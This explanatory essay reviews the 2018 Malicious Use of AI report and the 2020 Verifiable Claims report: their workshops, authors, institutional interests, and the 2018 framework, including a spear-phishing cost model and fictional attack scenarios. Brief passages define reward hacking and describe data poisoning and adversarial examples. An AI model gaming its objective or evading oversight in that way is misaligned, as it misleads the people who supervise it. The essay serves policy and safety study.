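# The 2018 Malicious Use Report and the 2020 Verifiable Claims Report on AI

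## What the two reports are and why they were written

In February 2018 and April 2020, two large, overlapping groups of researchers from universities, AI companies and non-profit organisations published long reports on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examines who might use AI to attack other people, and how to foresee or prevent such attacks. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) covers how outsiders can check what an AI developer says about its own systems and conduct.

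Each report began at a workshop. The first workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", was held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, and the 2018 report came out almost exactly a year later. The second was held in San Francisco in April 2019, and the 2020 report followed about a year later. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin were lead authors of both reports. Avin was at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk throughout. Brundage was at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the first report and had moved to OpenAI, an AI developer, by the second.

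### The research communities of the time

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups worked on what could go wrong with AI, but they had different problems in mind.

AI safety researchers study harm that nobody intended. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines far more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, set out a more practical research programme on accidents in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves at a task through experience. It described five problems that researchers could already study by experiment. These included reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the job the score was meant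 to measure, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system when people cannot check each piece of its work. Amodei, Olah and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness and policy, but left it to others.

Many of those others called their field AI ethics, or fairness, accountability and transparency. They mostly studied systems already in use, such as facial recognition and software that scores criminal defendants for risk. The 2020 report cites one such study, in which Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors found racial bias in a widely used health care algorithm that affected millions of patients. An ethics researcher would ask whose objective a system served, who was harmed by its mistakes and whether those people had any means of redress, while a safety researcher would tend to look for a badly specified objective. The field's two main conferences both date from 2018,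 according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), so this community was still building its institutions when the first report appeared.

Relations between the two fields were often poor. Critics of AI safety argued that speculative catastrophes drew money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people were already suffering. Engineers on the other side complained that a call for "justice" was little help in deciding what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call these the distraction argument and the scoping argument. They also found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 were between members of the same community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score about 3,500 papers on how far they dealt with the other field's concerns, and classified 95.4% as disengaged. Both studies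 mostly cover the years after the two reports, and the second probably exaggerates the split, since a paper on a narrow technical question has no particular reason to mention the other field.

A few months before the 2020 report, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the habit of sorting research into "near-term" and "long-term" work. They acknowledged that people had different priorities, but argued that the two labels lumped together several separate disagreements and hid chances to collaborate. Carina Prunkl also co-wrote the 2020 report.

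Computer security specialists, by contrast, assume that somebody is trying to break the system. Over decades they had developed routines for dealing with attackers, including staged attacks on their own organisations and conventions for reporting flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw in a widely used program commonly tells the maker first and allows time for a repair before going public. AI researchers had few comparable habits and usually published quickly and openly, often with their source code.

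The fourth group came from technology policy and included lawyers, defence analysts and digital rights advocates. They knew the history of earlier attempts to govern risky technologies, some of which had gone badly, such as the export controls on encryption software. Brundage and colleagues record a worry from the Oxford workshop that helps to explain why the organisers wanted this group to meet the engineers. Policymakers who did not understand the technology might write bad rules. Technical researchers might avoid the subject of misuse for fear that it would tarnish their field and bring on premature regulation, and the two reactions would reinforce each other.

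### Some terms from older fields

Much of the vocabulary of the two reports comes from security, arms control and accounting.

A technology is *dual-use* if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that searches software for weaknesses can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, and a drone that delivers parcels may differ little from one that delivers explosives. Brundage and colleagues considered AI dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence. On that view, researchers may not be able to avoid the problem by choosing harmless topics, although some topics call for more caution than others.

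*Red teaming* is a structured attempt to find flaws in a system or organisation by acting as an attacker would. In computer security, the red team plans and carries out the attack, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and sometimes a "blue team" defends.

An *audit* is a structured check of whether an organisation's past or present conduct fits the relevant principles, rules or norms. In a *third-party audit*, an independent body does the checking, as happens in finance. The auditor can see confidential material and has less reason than the company to report only good news.

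A *bounty* is a payment to outsiders who find and report a fault. By 2020, software companies had paid out many millions of dollars for security bugs. A *bias or safety bounty* would extend the practice to unfair or unsafe behaviour in an AI system. An *AI incident* is undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm. Developers have little reason to publicise their own incidents, because doing so embarrasses them and the lessons benefit others.

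*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Academics may also need a lot of it to reproduce a company's result or test a large model thoroughly, but by 2020 the big companies had far more than most universities.

### The motive for the 2018 report

By 2017, the possible misuse of AI had already come up in a congressional hearing, at a workshop organised by the White House and in a paper from the US Department of Homeland Security. Analysts had also examined particular dangers, such as an enemy taking over autonomous weapons. But Brundage and colleagues found no comprehensive analysis of AI and malicious intent, so they wrote the 2018 report to supply one.

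The gap arose because no research community had made deliberate harm its main subject. AI safety dealt with accidents, and the wider literature on AI and society had paid most attention to algorithmic bias, which is usually unintended too. The 2018 Malicious Use Report defined *malicious use* loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society.

The University of Cambridge's press announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, presents the 2018 report as the first comprehensive analysis of the malicious use of AI. The report itself is a little more careful and points to a 2017 Harvard study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, which covered similar ground with more emphasis on American national security. Allen then became a co-author of the 2018 report. The claim to be first therefore rests on the report's breadth, since it dealt with crime, terrorism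 and political repression as well as the military concerns of one country.

The spread of "deepfakes" in late 2017 gave the authors some encouragement while they were writing the 2018 report. These were videos in which software had put one person's face on another's body, and many were pornographic. Reddit and other websites tried to stop their spread, with partial success. The authors also wrote the report because they were excited about many uses of AI and thought that unchecked misuse could delay them. OpenAI also saw the report as a way to open a discussion. Its *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) describes two years of work on the company's internal policies, after which it wanted to involve a wider audience.

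The 2018 Malicious Use Report runs to about 100 pages. It covers only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. It leaves out indirect dangers such as mass unemployment, and harm from competition between people who mean no harm, such as rival developers who neglect safety to get ahead. After a general account of how AI could change attacks, the report presents fictional scenarios and discusses digital, physical and political security in turn. It then makes four broad recommendations, mainly to policymakers and AI researchers, and names four areas for further research: lessons from computer security, the openness of publication, a culture of responsibility among researchers, and technical and legal defences. The last part assesses whether attackers or defenders would gain more over the longer run, but does not claim to settle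 the question.

### From principles to evidence

Under the heading of responsibility, the 2018 Malicious Use Report left open what role ethical statements should play in AI research and who would enforce them. These questions soon became practical. Google and OpenAI both published principles for their AI work in 2018, and by the time of the 2020 Verifiable Claims Report, more than 80 AI organisations had done something similar.

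Brundage and colleagues welcomed these documents in 2020 as a first step, because a published principle at least gives people a standard to hold a developer to. But the principles were not binding. It was often unclear what a company would have to do differently to follow them, and people outside the company usually could not tell whether it had done so. This led to accusations of "ethics washing", which means using talk of ethics to improve a company's image while carrying on as before. Sincere companies also had no good way to show that they differed from insincere ones.

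The 2020 Verifiable Claims Report compared AI with air travel. Passengers rely on inspections, laws and technical standards when they board an aeroplane, not on the manufacturer's campaign about its commitment to safety. These safeguards took a long time to build, and the report conceded, in light of recent crashes of Boeing aircraft, that they still fail occasionally. AI developers had made similar public commitments to safety, but AI had very few safeguards of this kind.

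The Verifiable Claims report's second argument is about competition. Suppose two companies promise to test their systems carefully before release. Testing takes time, so if neither can see whether the other is keeping its promise, each has reason to fear that it will fall behind by keeping its own. Both may then test less carefully than they would like. Evidence that a rival can check would reduce that pressure. The argument applies equally to states with military AI programmes, although no higher authority can enforce agreements between them.

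The organisations behind the report gave the same motive in public, some in stronger words. In the announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, spoke of a "crisis of trust". Several of the authors asking for more than principles worked for OpenAI or Google, companies whose own principles were in question.

The project began with a wider subject, trust in AI development generally. The authors narrowed it during the writing, partly because outside reviewers pressed them to and partly because they lacked the expertise to cover everything that trust involves. They settled on *verifiable claims*, roughly statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. They concentrated on claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy, which cover the main concerns of AI safety, AI ethics and computer security without ranking them.

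Most of the 2020 report describes ten *mechanisms*, its term for any process, system or approach that produces evidence about a developer's behaviour. For each one, the report sets out a problem and makes a recommendation. Four are institutional: third-party audits, red teaming, bias and safety bounties, and the sharing of AI incidents. Three concern software: audit trails (records of how people built and used a system), research into how AI models work internally, and machine learning methods that protect personal data. The other three concern hardware: security features in the chips that run AI, precise measurement of the compute a project uses, and public funding so that academics can afford enough compute to test companies' claims.

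## How the workshops were run and who took part

### From the Oxford workshop to the 2018 report

A 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, probably helped fund the Oxford workshop. The grant went to AI researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, and the money came from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Bostrom (2015), in *IEET Fellows and Affiliate Scholars Receive AI Safety Grants*, put the sum at $1.5 million and described plans for a joint research centre to develop AI policies for governments and companies. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists the workshop as one of this centre's events. By then Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier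 Foundation (a digital rights group) and Yale's Information Society Project had confirmed they would send people.

Brundage and Avin co-chaired the meeting. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk later reported that the organisers had invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The organisers asked them to think about automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous weapons, and the political problems of owning and regulating advanced AI. The meeting ran under Chatham House rules, so participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. This makes it easier for company employees to speak freely, but it also means readers cannot trace an idea in the 2018 report to a particular speaker or employer.

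The talks on the first morning covered cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and emphasised risks that had received little attention. In the afternoon the participants split into small groups, which first worked through security scenarios and then looked for defences. A smaller group met on the second day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable. The vote guided the writing that followed, but the report's appendix doesn't give the result or name the voters.

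The report mentions a few points from the discussion elsewhere. Many participants doubted that formal verification, mathematically proving that a program will behave as intended, could handle modern AI systems. Brundage and colleagues recorded these doubts but still kept the subject on their list of research questions. Participants also discussed chips that would stop anyone from copying a trained model unless the original was deleted first.

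Brundage, Avin and some of the others then wrote a draft from the workshop notes and their own research, and sent it to all the participants and other specialists. Sixteen of the 36 participants became authors. Another ten authors are not on the attendance list, and some of them filled obvious gaps in expertise. Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson worked at Endgame, a computer security company, and had studied how machine learning can help malicious software evade detectors. Thomas Zeitzoff, a political scientist, had written about how social media affects conflict.

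### From the San Francisco workshop to the 2020 report

The organisers of the San Francisco workshop started with a white paper that divided trust in AI development into several dimensions, then invited experts on them. The topics included third-party auditing, machine learning methods that protect personal data, and secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a processor that protect the code and data inside them. Jingying Yang of the Partnership on AI, a forum of companies, universities and non-profit groups, helped host the workshop and later helped bring in more contributors, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development*.

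After the workshop, specialists drafted subsections on the subjects they knew. Five lead authors coordinated the work and recruited co-authors where the original group lacked expertise. The subsections changed a good deal as reviewers commented and as Brundage and colleagues narrowed the scope to "stay in our lane".

This way of working affected which ten mechanisms the report included. The authors focused mostly on mechanisms they had expertise in and for which the workshop had produced a concrete next step. They did not rank the ten against the alternatives, and they were unsure which claims about AI most needed checking. A proposal could therefore be left out because nobody who worked on it attended. This may have happened to protection for employees who raise concerns about their own company. The authors called safe channels for such concerns a key foundation for verifying claims, but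 did not include them among the ten.

Outside reviewers checked parts of the 2020 report for clarity and accuracy, but nobody formally peer reviewed the whole report, as its authors note. It is less clear whether the 2018 report was peer reviewed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk calls it a "peer-reviewed paper" on its website, but the report's appendix describes only the circulation of a draft among participants and other experts, which is consultation rather than independent review by a journal.

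Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) summarised and updated the 2020 report in a shorter *Science* article, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, and thanked two anonymous reviewers. The article has 12 authors and covers seven mechanisms. It leaves out all three hardware proposals, so this later review did not cover them.

### What the title pages show

The table compares the people behind the two reports, using the title pages and attendance lists. A person with several affiliations counts in every row that applies.

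| | 2018 report | 2020 report |
|---|---|---|
| People at the workshop | 36 | 35 |
| Authors | 26 | 59 |
| Authors who had been at the workshop | 16 | 14 |
| Authors from the Oxford and Cambridge centres that organised the first workshop | 11 | 8 |
| Authors from OpenAI | 3 | 10 |
| Authors from Google | 0 | 5 |

*How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018) gives 14 institutions for the 2018 report. The 2020 title page lists 30 numbered affiliations, but some overlap, since the Future of Humanity Institute is listed separately from the University of Oxford, which it was part of. However the institutions are counted, the second group was much broader. Centres at the two organising universities supplied over 40% of the authors in 2018 and about 14% in 2020.

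Both groups were nonetheless Western. Everyone who wrote the 2018 report worked at a British or American institution. The 2020 report added authors in Canada, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands, but none at an institution in Asia, Africa or Latin America. Brundage and colleagues remarked in 2020 that Western academics and technology company employees had written many of the existing AI principles, which therefore did not necessarily represent humanity's values as a whole, and the same caution applies to their own report.

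Both reports list their authors by contribution, unlike papers from many laboratories, where the last author is the senior researcher who directed the work. Dario Amodei of OpenAI comes last in the 2018 report, so he should have contributed least. The 2020 report starts with five lead authors who contributed equally and lists the rest in rough order of contribution, with Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, 58th of 59.

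Being named on the 2020 title page also doesn't mean that someone agreed with the whole report. A note there says that only the five lead authors should be taken to endorse every part of it. With so many people involved, the lead authors found it hard to make sure that everyone supported all of the text. It would therefore be wrong to write, for example, that 59 experts endorsed third-party audits. The corresponding note in the 2018 report covers workshop participants, not authors, but the 2018 authors acknowledged many disagreements among themselves and argued that these should not delay precautions.

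A grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work on the 2018 report, according to its acknowledgements. Cussins wrote about the report for the institute's website and did not mention the grant. The 2020 report's acknowledgements list no funder. The *Science* article has fuller disclosures, including that OpenAI funded Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, another of the five lead authors.

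### Who was in the room

Ten people attended both workshops: Brundage, Avin, Amanda Askell, Jack Clark, Peter Eckersley, Ben Garfinkel, Tim Hwang, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Helen Toner and Andrew Trask. The reports also share ten authors, only six of whom attended both workshops. Most of the other people involved took part in only one of the two projects.

The Oxford list gives each participant's employer. Ten of the 36 came from the organising centres. Another 12 worked elsewhere in universities, five of them at Oxford. Seven worked for AI companies: three at DeepMind, two at OpenAI, and one each at Google and Microsoft. Of these seven, only the two from OpenAI became authors, so OpenAI was the only AI developer on the title page. The remaining seven participants came from non-profit groups, a think tank, funders and a venture capital firm. No police force or government agency appears on the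 list, although the organisers had wanted experts in law enforcement.

Sorting the same people by field is less exact. AI safety was well represented, including by Amodei, Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Ross Anderson and Ben Laurie were established security specialists. Ulrike Franke, Paul Scharre and Heather Roff worked on drones or autonomous weapons, and Rebecca Crootof on the law that applies to them. Fairness was much less well represented, and the closest to a representative was Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote a widely read 2017 study of human-like bias in language software.

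The San Francisco list gives only names. Fourteen of the 35 people on it became authors, and the 2020 title page lists four of them at OpenAI and four at the Partnership on AI. Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, who also worked at OpenAI at the time, attended but did not become authors. More people at this workshop had a background in accountability and fairness. Joshua Kroll had co-written an influential legal article on holding algorithms to account, William Isaac had studied bias in predictive policing, and Genevieve Fried had co-written the 2019 report of the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre critical of the technology industry. None of the three became an author, though the acknowledgements thank Fried and Isaac for comments on drafts.

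The organisers of the San Francisco workshop gave the most detailed criticism of its guest list. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and none were trans or non-binary. Brundage and colleagues also wrote that people of colour were under-represented, especially women of colour, many of whom had relevant expertise. They would have liked more people from low-income communities, more people with disabilities, and a wider range of countries, religions and political views. They tried to correct this by recruiting new co-authors, but conceded that important areas of expertise were still missing. The appendix on the Oxford workshop contains no similar criticism of its guest list.

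### How far the reports joined ethics and safety

The 2018 report left out algorithmic bias because it is usually unintentional. This exclusion is consistent with the report's focus on deliberate attacks. Brundage and colleagues did not dismiss fairness, and in their closing sentence they hoped that AI would develop "not just safely and fairly but also securely".

But harms are hard to sort by intent. Suppose a government uses facial recognition to track a minority. The surveillance is deliberate, so it falls within the 2018 report, which discusses political repression at some length. If the software also misidentifies members of that minority more often than other people, the resulting wrongful arrests may be unintended and so fall outside the report, even though the same system harms the same people. A company that knows about such errors and sells the product anyway is even harder to classify.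 The definition kept the report manageable, but it also separated problems that an ethics researcher would probably have studied together.

The 2020 Verifiable Claims Report addresses fairness as well as safety, and it draws on the work of fairness researchers. It cites two reports from AI Now to support its claim that existing rules were inadequate. Its section on audits uses a framework by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors for checking algorithms inside a company. It suggests that outside auditors could build on "model cards", a format from Margaret Mitchell and co-authors for describing what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, and on "datasheets", a similar proposal for datasets from Timnit Gebru and co-authors.

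The 2020 report cites Raji, Mitchell and Gebru, but they are not among its 59 authors or the people it thanks for comments. Mitchell and Gebru worked at Google, as did five of the 59. There were some direct ties, since Yang had written a paper on documentation with Raji. Even so, the report was more successful at combining fairness researchers' published ideas with safety research than at involving the researchers themselves.

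The Verifiable Claims Report also adopted ideas from the AI ethics field selectively. In the conclusion, Brundage and colleagues accepted one of the field's central arguments, that proving a company's claim false may change nothing if the people harmed have no power to make the company act. They wrote that regulation would be needed for this reason. Yet none of the report's ten mechanisms gives affected people a say in what a company builds, or a means of redress when something goes wrong. A bounty might pay someone for reporting an unfair system, but it would not compensate the people the system had treated unfairly. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that such matters are part of being trustworthy, but placed them outside the report's scope.

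Some participants wanted closer cooperation and explained how it might work. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) puts ethics and safety under one heading and lists AI Now and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group, as products of the same community, though this does not show that their members worked together. Charlotte Stix, who also co-wrote the 2020 report, made a more practical suggestion with Matthijs Maas. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises it as an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which researchers with different priorities can support a common project without first agreeing on the reasons for it.

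The 2020 report is a fair example of such an agreement. Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about catastrophic accidents could both want an auditor to have access to a company's records, without settling which danger was greater. They might well disagree later about what an auditor with limited time should look at first.

### Developers as authors and as subjects

OpenAI had a larger role in the 2020 report than the count of ten authors suggests. Three of the five lead authors had a connection to the company, whose claims the proposed mechanisms were meant to check. Brundage and Krueger worked there, and Jasmine Wang did part of her work on the report while employed there.

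There was a good case for involving developers, because some of the problems are hard to see from outside. For example, the 2020 report recommends that a laboratory measure precisely how much computing power one project uses, and it cites OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 to show why this is difficult. People who had worked on large projects knew which records existed and which would be expensive to produce. Employees could also press for changes inside their own company. When the 2020 report came out, OpenAI announced that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

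The case against this choice of participants rests on incentives. Avin and colleagues made part of it themselves, observing that experts may have little incentive to address harms caused by their own organisations. They added that much of what is known about such harms comes from academics and investigative journalists, who have limited access to the systems and often a hostile relationship with the developers. Neither report lists a news organisation among its affiliations.

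One way to look for bias is to ask what a company would have to give up under the recommendations. Only one of the ten is aimed specifically at government, and it is for more public funding of computing power for academics. None proposes a new law. The recommendation on audits is to set up a task force to research the options, and the one on bounties is to run pilots. A developer could accept all ten recommendations and still decide for itself what to release and when.

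But the mild wording has other explanations. No established method for auditing AI systems existed in 2020, so it was reasonable to ask for research before compulsory audits. In the body of the report, the authors described private audits as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. They also asked developers to share more information about their own failures, which is not in a company's short-term interest. The evidence does not show that OpenAI or Google weakened the report, but it suggests that the authors favoured steps a willing company could take soon and gave less attention to what should happen if a company refused.

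People outside the companies also had something to gain. Heidy Khlaaf worked for Adelard, which the 2020 report gives as an example of a private body that could help to oversee AI. Academics would benefit from the extra computing power. The report also recommends sharing incidents, and the Partnership on AI was already working on a system for this. The conflict of interest was less direct in the 2018 report, because most of it concerns attackers. But it also suggests that researchers should sometimes publish less about their work, and a company may have commercial reasons to want the same.

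The title pages list all these employers, so the interests were not secret, but their effect on the text is harder to judge. Specialists drafted the parts of the 2020 report separately, but the subsections have no bylines, so readers cannot tell whether an OpenAI employee wrote the pages on how outsiders should audit companies like OpenAI.

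## How the 2018 report says AI changes attacks

The 2018 report bases its argument on six properties of AI that matter for security. From these, Brundage and colleagues concluded that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and change the typical character of attacks unless people developed adequate defences.

### The six properties

AI is *dual-use*, so an advance can help both attackers and defenders, but this alone does not show which side benefits more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) later proposed comparing how much a piece of knowledge helps each side, which is a more useful test for someone deciding what to publish.

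AI systems are often *efficient* and *scalable*. Brundage and colleagues called a system efficient if, once trained, it could do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if extra computing power or extra copies would let it do the task many more times. A facial recognition program is usually both, since its owner can run it on many camera feeds for much less than it would cost to pay people to watch them. The definition of efficiency excludes training, and AI still needed far more data than people did to learn most tasks.

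AI can also *exceed human ability*, as it had at chess and Go by 2018. Brundage and colleagues saw no reason in principle why human performance should be the limit in most other tasks, including harmful ones. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Brundage also warned about systems that are worse than people at a task but much easier to scale.

AI can also increase *anonymity and psychological distance*. Someone who kills with an autonomous weapon does not have to be at the scene or look at the victim.

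AI developments also *spread rapidly*. Because the field published so openly, researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks. Ideas and programs spread faster than equipment, because drones and powerful computers were harder to obtain.

Finally, AI systems have *new vulnerabilities* that differ from ordinary software bugs. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in the data a system learns from. An adversarial example is an input altered to make the system misclassify it, such as a picture of a stop sign with a few pixels changed, which a person would still recognise at once. Attackers can also exploit badly designed goals in autonomous systems.

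### From properties to effects

The table shows which properties lead to each change.

| Effect | Change | Properties responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Existing threats expand | More people can attack, more often and against more targets | Efficiency, scalability, rapid spread |
| Existing threats expand | People are more willing to attack | Anonymity, psychological distance |
| New threats appear | Attackers do things that no person could do | Exceeding human ability |
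| New threats appear | Attackers turn on AI systems themselves | New vulnerabilities |
| Typical attacks change | Attacks are more effective | Efficiency, scalability, exceeding human ability |
| Typical attacks change | Attacks are more finely targeted | Efficiency, scalability |
| Typical attacks change | Attackers are harder to identify | Anonymity |
| Typical attacks change | Attacks exploit weaknesses in AI more often | New vulnerabilities, together with wider use of AI |

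Dual use is not listed in the right-hand column because the whole argument depends on it. If AI were useful only for harmless tasks, its low cost and rapid spread would not matter to security.

Existing threats expand mainly because software replaces skilled labour. More people can then carry out attacks, and those already capable of them can attack more often. Some targets that were not worth the effort before become worth attacking.

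The argument about willingness has less support. Brundage and colleagues noted that military drone operators frequently develop post-traumatic stress, although they work far from the people they kill. These operators still have to watch the target and fire, and an autonomous weapon could remove that experience too. But soldiers under orders may not react like criminals or terrorists who chose their own victims, so it is uncertain how much this would affect attackers' willingness.

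The new threats in the 2018 report include software that imitates a particular person's voice, and swarms of drones too large for any team of people to steer. The vulnerabilities of AI could also make failures much larger. If one system controls many robots, a single successful attack on it could make them all fail together. The worst case in the report is an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons.

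The last effect is that AI reduces the trade-off attackers have usually faced between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each one. Brundage and colleagues used email fraud to explain why.

### The spear-phishing calculation

*Phishing* means tricking someone into giving up information or taking an action by posing as a trustworthy sender. *Spear phishing* uses facts about the victim to make the message more convincing. The most advanced spear phishing took a lot of skilled work, because the attacker had to choose a valuable target, study that person's contacts and write a plausible message. If software did part of this work, more people could attempt such attacks, perhaps even in languages they did not speak.

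The 2018 report makes this argument without a formula, but it can be written as one. Suppose each message costs *c*, a fraction *p* of messages succeed, and each success brings in *v*. The attacker takes in *pv* per message on average, so the attack is profitable when *pv* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *v* is greater than *c*/*p*. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Method | Cost per message | Success rate | Break-even value of a victim | Result of 100,000 messages if each victim yields $20 |
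|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same message to everyone | $0.0001 | 0.01% | $1 | $190 profit |
| Tailored by hand | $50 | 5% | $1,000 | $4.9 million loss |
| Tailored by software | $0.05 | 5% | $1 | $95,000 profit |

When a tailored message costs $50, the attacker profits only from victims worth more than $1,000, which rules out most people. If the cost falls to 5 cents, anyone worth more than $1 becomes a profitable target. Mass messages also break even at $1 a victim, but they fool only one person in 10,000, while tailored ones fool one in 20. Software that wrote less convincing tailored messages could still be dangerous. If they fooled only one person in 100, the attacker would break even at $5 a victim.

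*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a message at under one cent, so a price of five cents is not unrealistically low. But a crime has other costs besides writing the message.

Brundage and colleagues took the trade-off between scale and effectiveness from a 2010 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. That paper explains why most internet users escape harm even when they neglect basic precautions. An attacker who spends effort on each victim needs victims of above-average value, and wealth is so concentrated that very few people qualify. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Knowing the name might occasionally let an attacker into an account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information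 was worth. Programs that can read social media cheaply weaken this protection.

Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) added two costs that the simple calculation leaves out. One is the cost of turning access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who accept a stolen payment and send it on in a form that the bank cannot reverse. A thief can use each mule only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. If this step costs $200 per victim, the break-even value in the example falls about sixfold, from $1,200 to $201, rather than a thousandfold as in the simple calculation.

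The other cost Herley describes is finding the right victims. Suppose that only one person in 10,000 would both fall for an attack and yield money, and that the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. The attacker then has the very difficult task of finding a visible trait that is about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. How selective the attacker must be depends on the cost of each attempt. If a success brings in $1,000, an attacker who spends $50 per attempt needs one success in 20, but one who spends 5 cents needs only one in 20,000 and could make a profit by choosing people at random. Cheap automation can therefore remove the need to select victims, as long as cashing out is also cheap.

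*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) also puts the fixed cost of building an AI phishing tool at about $16,120. Spread over 5,000 targets, this cost would raise the break-even value in the example from $1 to about $65, but over a million targets it would add only about 30 cents. The study estimates that AI is already more profitable than human experts for groups of around 5,000 people, but notes that large profits may not last once people adapt.

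These costs limit the effect that Brundage and colleagues described but do not reverse it. In 2016, Herley still classed spear phishing as an attack that does not scale. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that language models, AI systems that process and write text, would let criminals tailor attacks to each user. They also found that some of the attacks they tried were too expensive for wide use.

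### Digital, physical and political security

The 2018 report applies the framework to three domains and illustrates each with fictional scenarios that are not meant as definite forecasts. For each domain it also lists *points of control*, places where someone could intervene to reduce the risk.

Digital security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. In one scenario, large companies and parts of some Western governments use AI to find and repair flaws in their software. A year or two later, organised criminals adopt similar tools and release "WannaLaugh", a program that locks people's devices until they pay €300. Up-to-date computers mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and household gadgets do not, and tens of millions of people have to pay. Automatic countermeasures eventually stop the outbreak but also disable millions more devices.

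This was still speculative in early 2018, when Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, only experiments by security researchers. Most of the points of control they listed were familiar. Users can learn to recognise fraud, and researchers can report flaws to the maker before publishing them. Police can deter attackers if they can identify them, which is often difficult, especially across borders. Large companies have an important advantage because one good spam filter protects everyone who uses the service and improves with the data they supply, but a successful attack on a central system does more damage. AI-based defences may also introduce new weaknesses, because developers had paid little attention to attackers who knew about the defences and planned around them.

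Physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure. In the report's fictional example, a cleaning robot slips in among identical robots at a government ministry and works alongside them until it recognises the finance minister, then explodes. Investigators find the shop that sold it, but the buyer paid in cash and they have no other leads. The robot is a widely available product, and its autonomy helps the attacker stay anonymous.

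Hardware offers some points of control that software does not. One company, DJI, had about 70% of the consumer drone market, so regulators could affect most drones by dealing with a few manufacturers. Shops can restrict sales, and governments can control access to explosives. Cussins cited the cleaning robot as a reason to make owners register their robots. Registration might have given the investigators a name, although a careful attacker could use a false one. Radar, nets and other physical defences are expensive, so airports and military bases can afford them but most crowded public places cannot. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues expected the gap between attack and defence to grow in the near term.

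Political security concerns a society's ability to hold free and truthful debate and to carry out policies legitimately. In the report's scenario, a man called Avinash is angry with his government. He writes long complaints online, then buys smoke bombs and materials for a protest sign. A police officer comes for him at work because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him, and the officer dismisses his objections by citing its 99.9% accuracy. Even if the system wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 1,000, it would flag about 10,000 harmless people in a country of ten million.

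Many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most citizens but could not afford to make full use of it. AI lowers the cost of watching each person, as it lowers the cost of phishing each target, so these governments no longer have to concentrate on a few prominent opponents.

The political points of control include tools for detecting forged videos, methods of proving recordings genuine, encryption, and education. Brundage and colleagues gave a large role to social media companies, which can limit how quickly an account spreads material or require users to prove who they are. But these measures are meant to protect debate in democracies, and the researchers conceded that it would be even harder to stop authoritarian governments from fully using AI. Encryption might have helped Avinash a little if he had kept his complaints private, but a rule tying accounts to real identities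 could have made him easier to find.

### What the framework leaves out

The 2018 report does not cover algorithmic bias, accidents, mass unemployment or races between developers. It also leaves out conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too quickly. Brundage and colleagues described such threats, which arise between parties who mean no harm, as real and urgent, and called for further study.

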